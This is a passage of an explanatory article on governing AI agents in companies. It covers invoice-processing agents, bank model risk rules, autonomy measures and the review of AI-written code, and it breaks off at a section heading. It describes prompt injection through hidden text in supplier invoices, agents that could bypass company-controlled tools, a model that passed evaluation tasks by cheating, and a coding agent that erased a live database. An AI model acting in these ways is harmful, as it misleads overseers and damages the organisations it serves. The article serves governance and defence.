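# Governing AI Agents That Act on Their Own Inside Organisations

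## AI agents and the review processes that came before them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and process paperwork. Governing agents means deciding which of them may run, what each may do, and who is responsible for the result. Most organisations started with procedures they had built for an older kind of AI, which produced scores or forecasts for people to act on.

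There is no settled definition of an agent. But the IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's digital regulator, lists parts that most agents share: a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and protocols. An agent that processes a supplier's invoice for payment uses all of them.

### One invoice, from inbox to payment

When a supplier emails a bill as a PDF, a clerk in an ordinary accounts department opens it, identifies the sender, types the amounts into the accounting system, compares them with what the company ordered and received, gets someone's approval and pays. Microsoft sells an agent that does the first part of this job inside Business Central, its business management software. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* sets out the steps.

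The model is the language model at the centre of the agent. It interprets the text it receives and picks the next step. Its output is only text, so it cannot open a mailbox or save a record on its own.

Instructions are the standing plain-language text that sets the agent's role and limits. Microsoft's agent gets general instructions for handling invoices rather than hardcoded steps. The model reads the captions and tooltips on each page of the accounting software and works out where to click and what to enter. This makes the agent adaptable, but it also means that an outdated instruction can do real damage. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a $45,000 invoice. The written procedure sent anything under $50,000 down the standard route, but the company had since started requiring procurement review above $25,000 without updating the procedure. The agent retrieved a supplier record flagged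 for procurement review, then a purchase order still awaiting procurement approval. It noted that the supplier was approved and the amounts matched, and continued.

Memory stores information from earlier in the task or from past dealings that the model needs but that isn't in its current input. Microsoft's Payables Agent uses a supplier's previous invoices to propose an account for each line of a new one. It makes fewer suggestions for companies with a short transaction history, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

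Planning means breaking the goal into steps and revising them when one fails. If the agent cannot tell which supplier sent the invoice, it stops and asks a human supervisor, who can tell it to create a new supplier record. The agent fills in the record from the PDF and leaves it blocked until a person clears it. Microsoft includes the block because companies usually phone a new supplier's finance department before they trust its bank details, and auditors often insist on it. Once someone lifts the block, the agent tries again to identify the supplier and moves on to the invoice lines. *Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model calls a tool and uses the result to choose the next call.

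The agent uses tools for everything it does outside the model. One collects the email, another extracts text from the PDF, and others search the supplier list and write the draft. The tools and their permissions determine the agent's action-space, which is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act, so an agent can have wide autonomy over a small action-space, or the reverse. Microsoft kept this agent's action-space small. The agent drafts invoices but never posts them to the ledger by itself, and a person must approve any new supplier and each draft before it becomes a purchase invoice.

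Microsoft's agent does not yet compare invoices with purchase orders, which is the next thing a clerk would do. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes that job. The agent gets six invoices, must check each line against the purchase order and the record of goods received, and may post only the invoices that match in full. While it is working, somebody corrects a goods receipt to account for rejected units, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. The posting tool also returns only the status "submitted", so the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened. Both complications are routine in an accounts department, and an agent that plans once and never rechecks would handle them badly.

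Protocols are shared formats that let an agent work with tools and other agents, including those of other companies. They matter most at the last step, payment. Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) describes a pilot that Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced in October 2026. The buyer approves an invoice and the payment instructions. BILL's agent, which is listed in Visa's directory of agents, then starts the payment with a tokenised credential, a stand-in for the real payment details. Billtrust recognises the agent at the supplier's portal and lets it complete the payment without a conventional login. No employee has to authenticate the payment, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), but the agent does not choose which invoices to pay. The three companies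 have not disclosed how many payments the pilot has handled.

The designers of both products chose to keep a person making the decisions at the points where money could go astray. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about the alternative, a single agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Finance departments have spent decades dividing those powers among different people.

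The invoice is also a risk because someone outside the company wrote it. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone can add a line to a PDF, in type too small for a clerk to notice, that tells the agent to treat the sender as an approved supplier or to change the bank details on file. If the model complies, the agent follows an outsider's instructions using the company's permissions. This is called prompt injection. The IMDA points out that an agent's tools make prompt injection more dangerous, because the injected text can lead the agent to leak or alter the data it can access. Microsoft tested its agent with malicious invoices before release, and it recommends that companies keep the agent's mailbox internal so that an employee sees each invoice before forwarding it to the agent.

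### How banks learned to govern models

Banks had used statistical models for decades before AI agents, to decide on loans, value investments and work out how much capital to hold. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on controlling these models. Bankers know the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) by its letter number, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) contains the full text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 after fifteen years and left generative and agentic AI out of scope.

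The regulators defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on such estimates. The regulators attributed it to errors in the model and to the use of sound models for purposes they weren't built for. Model risk management, the practice of listing, validating and monitoring the models an organisation relies on, has to address both causes.

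A bank should start by keeping a firm-wide inventory of the models it uses, is building or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its expected use and any restrictions, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Every model has an owner in the business who is accountable for its use and performance and must report new or changed models promptly.

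The next step is documentation, which begins with a clear statement of purpose. The OCC says it should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how the model works, its limits and its assumptions. The regulators recognised that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and advised banks to give them incentives to do so.

The bank then validates the model before anyone uses it. Validators examine the theory and the data, change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, and feed in extreme values to find where the model breaks down. If they find serious faults, the bank should bar the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until the faults are fixed. The guidance lets a bank that lacks the data for a proper validation use the model anyway, provided it records the gap, tells the users and senior management, and adds other controls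 to compensate.

The principle behind all of this is "effective challenge", by which the regulators meant critical analysis from objective, informed people who can get things changed. They broke it down into incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, enough technical skill to argue with the people who built it, and enough standing in the bank for a negative finding to count. Standing is probably the hardest of these to provide, but the challenge is not effective if managers can overrule the validators without consequence.

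Under SR 11-7, review continues after a model is approved, so critics are wrong to describe the guidance as a one-time check. Banks should review every model at least once a year and compare its estimates with what happened. They should log all changes to the code, let only approved people make them, and validate any material change before it takes effect. They should also track how often staff override the model's output, because a high rate often means that the model needs rebuilding. The regulators said outright that validation cannot eliminate model risk, and they designed the rest of the system on that basis.

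### The release review in a technology company

Technology companies have no single document equivalent to SR 11-7, and their reviews differ in detail. But their pre-release reviews, which an AI system must pass before people may use it, usually follow similar steps.

The team that wants to launch a system fills in an intake form covering what the system does, who will use it, what data it touches, which model it runs on and who is responsible for it. Reviewers use the answers to assign a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny the system gets. A tool that summarises internal meetings may need only a short checklist, while a system that screens job applicants will go to lawyers and to privacy and security specialists. The team runs the tests required for that tier and fixes any problems they reveal. The system goes live once a manager with the authority to block it has signed off. If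 the team later makes a large change, it fills in the form again and the system goes back through review.

Tiering takes more judgement than any other step. The IMDA describes how the automation company Dayos did it before launching an agent to handle its own IT requests. Staff scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent can act. The agent does not handle the last 10%, such as security changes. Dayos tiered each kind of action separately, whereas an ordinary review gives the whole system one tier.

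Microsoft's invoice agent is a fair example of the testing step. Microsoft ran it on hundreds of invoice scenarios and compared its extracted data, supplier matches and account suggestions with the work of human reviewers. Separate safety tests covered harmful content and attempts to manipulate the agent. Microsoft's FAQ gives no scores for either set of tests, so an outsider can see what kind of review took place but can't judge how hard it was to pass.

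### A credit-scoring model under review

The older review process works best in cases like lending. Suppose a bank wants a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The developers fit the model to past loans with known outcomes. Its inputs include income, existing debts and payment history, and its output is one probability. The bank then sets a rule to approve applicants below 5%, decline those above 10%, and send everyone in between to a loan officer.

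The model's inventory entry is easy to write. Its purpose is personal loans, its output is a probability of default, and its owner is the consumer lending unit. Validators can run precise tests, such as checking whether the model usually ranked borrowers who later defaulted as riskier than those who repaid. They can also compare its estimates with those of a commercial model or with credit bureau data, both of which the OCC suggests as benchmarks.

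The strongest check is back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Say the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default. The expected number of defaults is 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the actual number should fall between 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. If 380 people default, either the model understates the risk or the borrowers have changed, and the validators have to find out which. (Defaults cluster in recessions, so a careful validator would allow a wider range than this.)

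The process suits the system because the system is narrow. The model produces the same kind of estimate for every application, and the bank eventually learns whether each one was accurate, which gives it thousands of cases for checking the model. The same inputs give the same score until somebody installs a new version.

Even here a review can go out of date. The bank has to wait a year to learn who defaulted. The regulators warned that when a bank changes its lending standards without updating the model to match, it can make costly decisions before the figures show that the model's performance has declined. They proposed adding early warning measures that start soon after launch. This bank might count missed first payments.

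### What the old process takes for granted

The steps work only if five things are true of the system under review, and all five are true of the credit model. Neither SR 11-7 nor the typical intake form lists these conditions.

1. The organisation knows the system exists. Nobody can validate a model that nobody reported. The regulators saw that this could fail, since they asked internal auditors to check whether the inventory was complete. They also singled out spreadsheets and other applications that users build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk.

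2. Its purpose is fixed. Validators judge a model against its intended use, so their verdict covers that use and no other. A bank that wants to score mortgage applicants with its personal-loan model has to do more validation first.

3. One team owns it. Somebody has to supply the documents, answer the validators' questions and take the blame for poor performance. In the bank this is the consumer lending unit, and it stays the consumer lending unit even if an outside firm built the model.

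4. It changes only at known moments. Approval in March means something in June because the model in June is the one the validators tested, or because a change log shows exactly what is different. The yearly review depends on this too. It assumes that little will happen between one look and the next that the bank did not itself decide on.

5. A person or a fixed program stands between its output and any action. The credit model has never lent anyone money. It produces a probability, and a loan officer or a few lines of lending software with a 5% threshold does the rest. Systems built on language models can work this way as well. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations on the n8n platform, describes an invoice pipeline in which a model extracts the supplier and the amounts. Fixed code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the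 result with existing records, and some cases go to a person for review. If the model misreads an amount there, the error still has to get past checks that somebody wrote in advance.

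## What sets a self-executing agent apart from earlier AI

In the n8n invoice pipeline, a programmer decided in advance what would happen to each amount the model extracted. An agent makes most such decisions as it works. Agents differ from the credit-scoring model in six traits that matter for governance, though few agents have all six and some older software has one or two.

### Six differences that matter for governance

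The first difference is that an agent acts, while the credit model only advised. The software around the language model scans its output for tool calls, such as an instruction to update a record, and carries them out. A bad estimate from the credit model had no effect until a loan officer or a lending program used it, whereas a bad tool call may have changed the record before anyone reads it. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, points out that an agent that handles money or personal records can do more damage with one misstep than an agent that summarises internal documents. In practice, the line between acting and advising is blurred. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, led to at least one tool call, but so did 21.9% of requests to ChatGPT.

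An agent also chooses its actions and their parameters while it runs. Anyone who can read a conventional program's code can list the operations it might perform. An agent's code contains a set of tools and a loop, and the model picks the next tool and fills in the parameters, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. The model's output is partly random, so the same agent can take different steps on the same task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports tasks that took from a handful of steps to thousands, and concludes that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at the design stage because there is no single behaviour to verify.

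Parameters are hard to control with ordinary access rules. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe that a network rule allowing an agent to reach the payments system does not limit which payments it may make. Both work for Aurite AI, which is piloting a control system for agents. Neither their paper nor Kaptein and colleagues' measures outcomes. Their claim that nobody can know the set of possible actions when writing the rules goes a little too far. Microsoft's invoice agent has a limited set of tools, so a reviewer can list the kinds of action it might take, though not every value it might enter. The claim is much stronger for an agent that can write and run code, since code can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow.

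The risk of an agent's work depends on the sequence of steps as well as on each step. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far in a task. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. It has permission to do both, and an inspector who looked at either step alone would see nothing wrong, but the combination may be a data leak. The result of each step becomes part of the text the model reads before choosing the next, so figures from a confidential file can turn up in a message much later. Validators of the credit model could sample its scores one at a time, but an agent's steps need checking against what came before them, which is the idea behind rules on execution paths.

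Memory extends the same problem from one task to the next. Microsoft's agent suggests accounts for a new invoice based on the supplier's earlier invoices, so its suggestions in June can differ from those in March even if nobody has installed a new version. That does little harm while a person checks every draft. A greater worry is that an agent could store a false statement or an injected instruction and read it back weeks later, during unrelated work. Agents that run code can change themselves more directly, by editing their own instructions or writing new tools. An agent might write its own function for sending email that bypasses the email tool the company controls. Kaptein and colleagues thought in March 2026 that most agents in companies could not yet run code so freely.

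An agent has to use someone's credentials to reach company systems. Those systems were designed around employees, who join and leave, and long-lived services that engineers set up once, but an agent may exist for only a single task. The easy workaround is to lend it an employee's login. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that every later log then records the agent's actions as that employee's. The agent also gets all of the employee's access, including access it doesn't need. This breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access needed for its task.

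Finally, an agent can start other agents. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes one night's work on an iPhone app. A session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acted as manager and wrote no code. For each new feature, it started an agent, approved that agent's plan, had two other agents review the result, and merged the feature once the first agent had fixed the problems they found. Completing eleven features this way took 34 agent sessions, including the reviewers and the manager. An organisation that required a registration form for each session would have had 34 forms to complete for that night's work.

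Agents that delegate tasks to each other can also jointly break a rule that none of them has broken alone. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisory staff and its traders from sharing information. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then passes a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information closely related to the deal, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted data. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, and only someone who could see both execution paths would find the problem.

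### Action-space and autonomy

A company can change an agent's action-space (what it can do) independently of its autonomy (how far it decides for itself). It widens the action-space by adding tools or permissions, and raises autonomy by setting a vaguer goal or removing points at which the agent must wait for a person. Four kinds of agent now in use combine the two in different ways.

Microsoft's invoice agent, which only drafts records and stops for a person at each point that matters, is low on both scales.

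Agents that monitor computer systems have high autonomy but a small action-space. They work unprompted, but mostly observe and report. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude scored 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on whether systems were running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

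Claude Code on its default settings is the reverse. It has a very large action-space because it can edit files and run programs, but a person has to approve each action. Blahunka's overnight agents had a similar action-space but far more autonomy, since another agent approved their plans.

The last two cases use the same product, Claude Code, so a reviewer could not place it on the autonomy scale without knowing how its user had set it up. Anthropic likewise concludes from its data that autonomy depends on the model, the product and the user's habits together, and that tests before release cannot fully capture it.

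Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored only 3.2 for autonomy, but their risk score of 4.4 was among the highest. The scores are also rough. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk, which looks low for a program that can lose its owner's money. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real, and it suggests using the scores only to compare one kind of action with another.

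Action-space is usually the easier of the two for a company to control, because an administrator can remove a permission and be confident it is gone. *When AI Starts Acting*, a commentary by the consultancy Code Partners on Singapore's framework for agents, identifies attention to action-space as the framework's main strength.

### How errors accumulate

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, that an error at one step makes an error at the next no more or less likely, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then the chance of getting every step right, which for n steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times:

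- 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- 69 steps: 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%
- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right to finish the 100-step task nine times in ten.

This is too pessimistic for most real agents, because they can notice and repair mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line can run a test, read the error message and try again. If the agent in the example caught and fixed 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps would leave an error behind, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly would rise to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. Blahunka's routine depended on this kind of repair. Each agent had to supply tests and a screen recording to prove that the feature worked, and had to prove it again after fixing the problems the reviewers found.

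The assumption of independent errors is wrong too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs a model six times on each of its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for the older model GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on roughly half of its attempts at these tasks. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would end the same way only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Much of the failure seems to come from a lasting mismatch between the model and the task, so running a failed task again will often produce another failure. For the same reason, a second copy of the same model may be a poor reviewer of the first copy's work.

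An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. The agent that processed the $45,000 invoice had read the flag for procurement review and carried on, so as far as it could tell, it had nothing to repair. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) thinks unnoticed mistakes explain many stories of agents building complex software for days without help. Gorman, who trains software developers, recommends mutation testing, which means planting small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Gorman says this usually reveals a high chance that the agent's code is broken and its owner doesn't know. Damage can build up even when each change works. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* reports a failed experiment at the software company HumanLayer and results from a test called SlopCodeBench, in which unattended agents gradually made sound code impossible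 to maintain. Gorman and Horthy are both known sceptics of unattended coding, so their examples show that silent failure happens but not how common it is.

Some mistakes cannot be undone even if the agent notices them at once. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), but a long task can easily involve hundreds of calls.

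### How long agents work in practice

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how much an agent can do, and people often misread it. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act alone. When an agent completes a task, it usually does so several times faster than a person.

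The strongest models are becoming too capable for this method to measure reliably. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed tasks by cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval so wide that it meant little, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and its original tasks cannot support reliable estimates above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges in its full title that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable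 Tasks* (2026) summarises the update's finding that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

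Developers' usage records show what people let agents do in practice. Anthropic timed Claude Code from when it started work on a request until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed to it. Anthropic believes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the smooth rise lends it some support.

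Users also came to trust Claude Code with more autonomy. Those with fewer than 50 sessions set it to run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also have been attempting harder work. Claude Code limited its own autonomy too. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

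Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. These figures come from one company's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find.

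OpenAI's records are more recent and show heavier use. Johnston and colleagues added up the time Codex spent working for each user in a day, leaving out pauses of more than 30 minutes. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock for one person. That average had risen by nearly 88% since early April. It is hard to see how anyone could follow that much work in a day, let alone approve each step.

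Running several agents at once is still less common outside OpenAI. About two-thirds of users with business accounts never did so during the week studied, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff, who have unlimited use and extensive training. But outside users are giving agents longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% had. These figures rely on a model's estimates of task length for a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the others were its paid contractors.

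An agent's running time can overstate how long it spends making decisions. Blahunka's agents ran for 14.6 hours, but the model was active for only 26% of that time, or a little under four hours. The agents spent the rest waiting, much of it for tests and builds to finish.

Long hours don't guarantee good results either, and people are evidently willing to let agents work alone well before the agents are reliable. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra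 at real work?*, tried six models, including two of the strongest available to the public, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Are these just familiar software risks?

A security engineer could fairly object that little of this is new. Trading programs placed orders by themselves long before language models existed, and other software already held credentials and started other programs. Finance departments separate duties because two permissions that are harmless on their own can together allow fraud. Even prompt injection has a precedent in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

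Singapore's framework partly takes this view. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), presents it as an extension of the 2020 general AI framework and emphasises that humans remain ultimately accountable. But Apolitical notes that neither the 2020 framework nor its 2024 successor for generative AI anticipated systems that act. They did not cover unauthorised actions, errors that spread through connected systems, or behaviour that emerges only when several agents interact.

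The objection is right about the purpose of governance and many of the remedies. Kaptein and colleagues, who want a new kind of control, accept that organisations have always tried to get useful work from automated systems while limiting the harm from violations. They also count access control as real enforcement. An agent without permission to send email cannot send any, even if a malicious document contains instructions to do so. For an agent like Microsoft's invoice agent, which has few tools and leaves the decisions to people, a company that applies its existing rules on access and separation of duties has already done most of what governance requires.

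Not all of those remedies work for agents with more freedom, however. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. Oswal and Cadeddu think the older controls were designed for people and conventional services, not that they were designed badly. Separation of duties, for instance, works when somebody knows in advance which permissions are dangerous together. An agent with 100 tools has 4,950 possible pairs of tools, and whether an email is a leak depends on what the agent read before sending it.

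## Software written with AI, by programmers and by other staff

Software engineering, where agents do much of their work, had good controls long before AI. In most software companies, a second programmer reads each change, automated tests run on it, and it reaches customers in stages. Those controls are now under strain, partly because professional programmers produce far more code with coding agents doing much of the writing. Employees who are not programmers also build working applications and agents by describing what they want, often outside any software process. A company may be able to handle the larger volume of code by hiring more reviewers, but that does not help with code that is never sent for review.

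### How much code AI writes

AI-written code looks much like other code once a programmer has saved it, so its share is hard to measure. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to spot AI-generated functions in 80 million contributions by 200,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share much of the world's software. Moving to 30% AI use raised a developer's quarterly contributions by only 2.4%. But the data end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

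Coding agents often leave traces, such as a signature in the note attached to a change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace and found 850,157 changes by Claude Code in a single snapshot. Most adoption studies look only for bot accounts. That method would have found 3.3% of these changes, so estimates based on it are probably far too low.

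*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents each month as of June 2026. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code, and most review happens there. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that agents write about half of the company's code, The Stack reports. Anthropic gave a figure of 70% to 90% for its own code, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies sell coding agents, and these shares depend heavily on what each company counts as written by AI.

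### One change and its four safeguards

Suppose a programmer at a wholesaler asks a coding agent for a web page where customers can download their old invoices. The agent writes 400 lines of code in 15 minutes. The code has one serious fault, which security specialists call broken access control. It checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor, so any customer who changes the invoice number in the web address can read another customer's invoice. The change now has to pass four safeguards.

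In peer review, another programmer reads the pull request and approves it or asks for corrections. A reviewer who knows the product and has time to think will probably ask whose invoices the page can fetch, but the reviewer may not have the time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) draws together research showing that reviewers find fewer defects in large changes, and that under time pressure they approve hastily or leave changes unreviewed. Coding agents make it easy to submit many large changes.

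Automated tests run the new code and compare the results with what the programmer expected. The agent usually writes these tests too. For example, it might test that a customer with a login can download an invoice and that a visitor without a login can't. Both tests could pass, but if the agent never considered that one customer might try to download another's invoice, its tests won't cover that case. Passing tests are also weak evidence of quality more generally. Nolan cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding benchmark.

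A security scan searches the code for known dangerous patterns, such as a password written into the program or a database command built from text a visitor types. The invoice page contains neither, and its fault is a missing line. A pattern search can't detect that fault because it doesn't check what this company wanted the code to do. Somebody also has to judge the warnings that scans produce, so more code means more warnings for the same few people to review.

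The last safeguard is staged release. The company gives the page to 1% of customers, watches for crashes and slow responses, and then extends it to everyone. This catches many faults that the other checks miss, but it can miss a page that delivers the wrong person's invoice, because that page neither crashes nor slows down. It is also harder to trace a fault to one change when dozens went out that day. Some programmers skip the stages. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code both make and carry out changes to a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live site, including a database with years of course records. Grigorev recovered the data with help from the hosting company.

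For the invoice page, then, almost everything depends on the human reviewer. That is also the safeguard a company can least easily expand.

### When reviewers fall behind

If a team receives 60 changes a day and its reviewers can clear only 40, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 100 after a five-day week. A change submitted then waits 2.5 working days (100 ÷ 40) before anyone opens it. After four weeks at these rates, the backlog is 400 changes and the wait is ten working days.

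If the number of changes rises from 40 to 60, the team could add 50% more reviewers, spend a third less time on each change (for example, 8 minutes instead of 12), or let a third of the changes through without human review.

One company did some of each. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software business whose technology chief had announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. (To merge a pull request is to accept it into the shared code.) The researchers had the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. This is what happened to review:

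| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because volume had tripled, reviewers were commenting on about two-thirds more changes in total than before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7). The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and approved the rest without comment.

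Output per developer at the company roughly doubled, and the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The share of changes that undid an earlier change, which programmers call reverts, stayed flat. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Reverts are a crude measure of quality, because they miss security holes that nobody has found and code that works but will be expensive to maintain. The company may also have applied its AI-authored label more often to safer changes. The company was close to a best case, since it had many new projects and no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI.

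Volunteer projects seem to have moved the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public projects on GitHub and found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for changes written by people. But the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% of pull requests by humans. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. An organisation that reports its own review rate should state which definition it uses.

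The most dramatic figures come from vendors. Treude and Baltes quote Faros AI, which sells analytics on developers' work. It compared periods of low and high AI use at its customers and found that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Treude and Baltes warn that such counts, which come from pull-request records, miss any review a developer does in conversation with the agent. But many developers may not always do such a review. In a January 2026 survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-scanning software, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

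Some projects have reduced the number of incoming changes by restricting who may contribute. This was the most commonly adopted response in the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed. Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts code only from its own maintainers, and Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from strangers no maintainer has vouched for. Ghostty's maintainers explained that the effort of writing code used to deter careless contributions, and agents have removed that effort. A company can't bar its own engineers from contributing, but it can cap how much unreviewed work each of them has open.

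### Whether AI-written code has more faults

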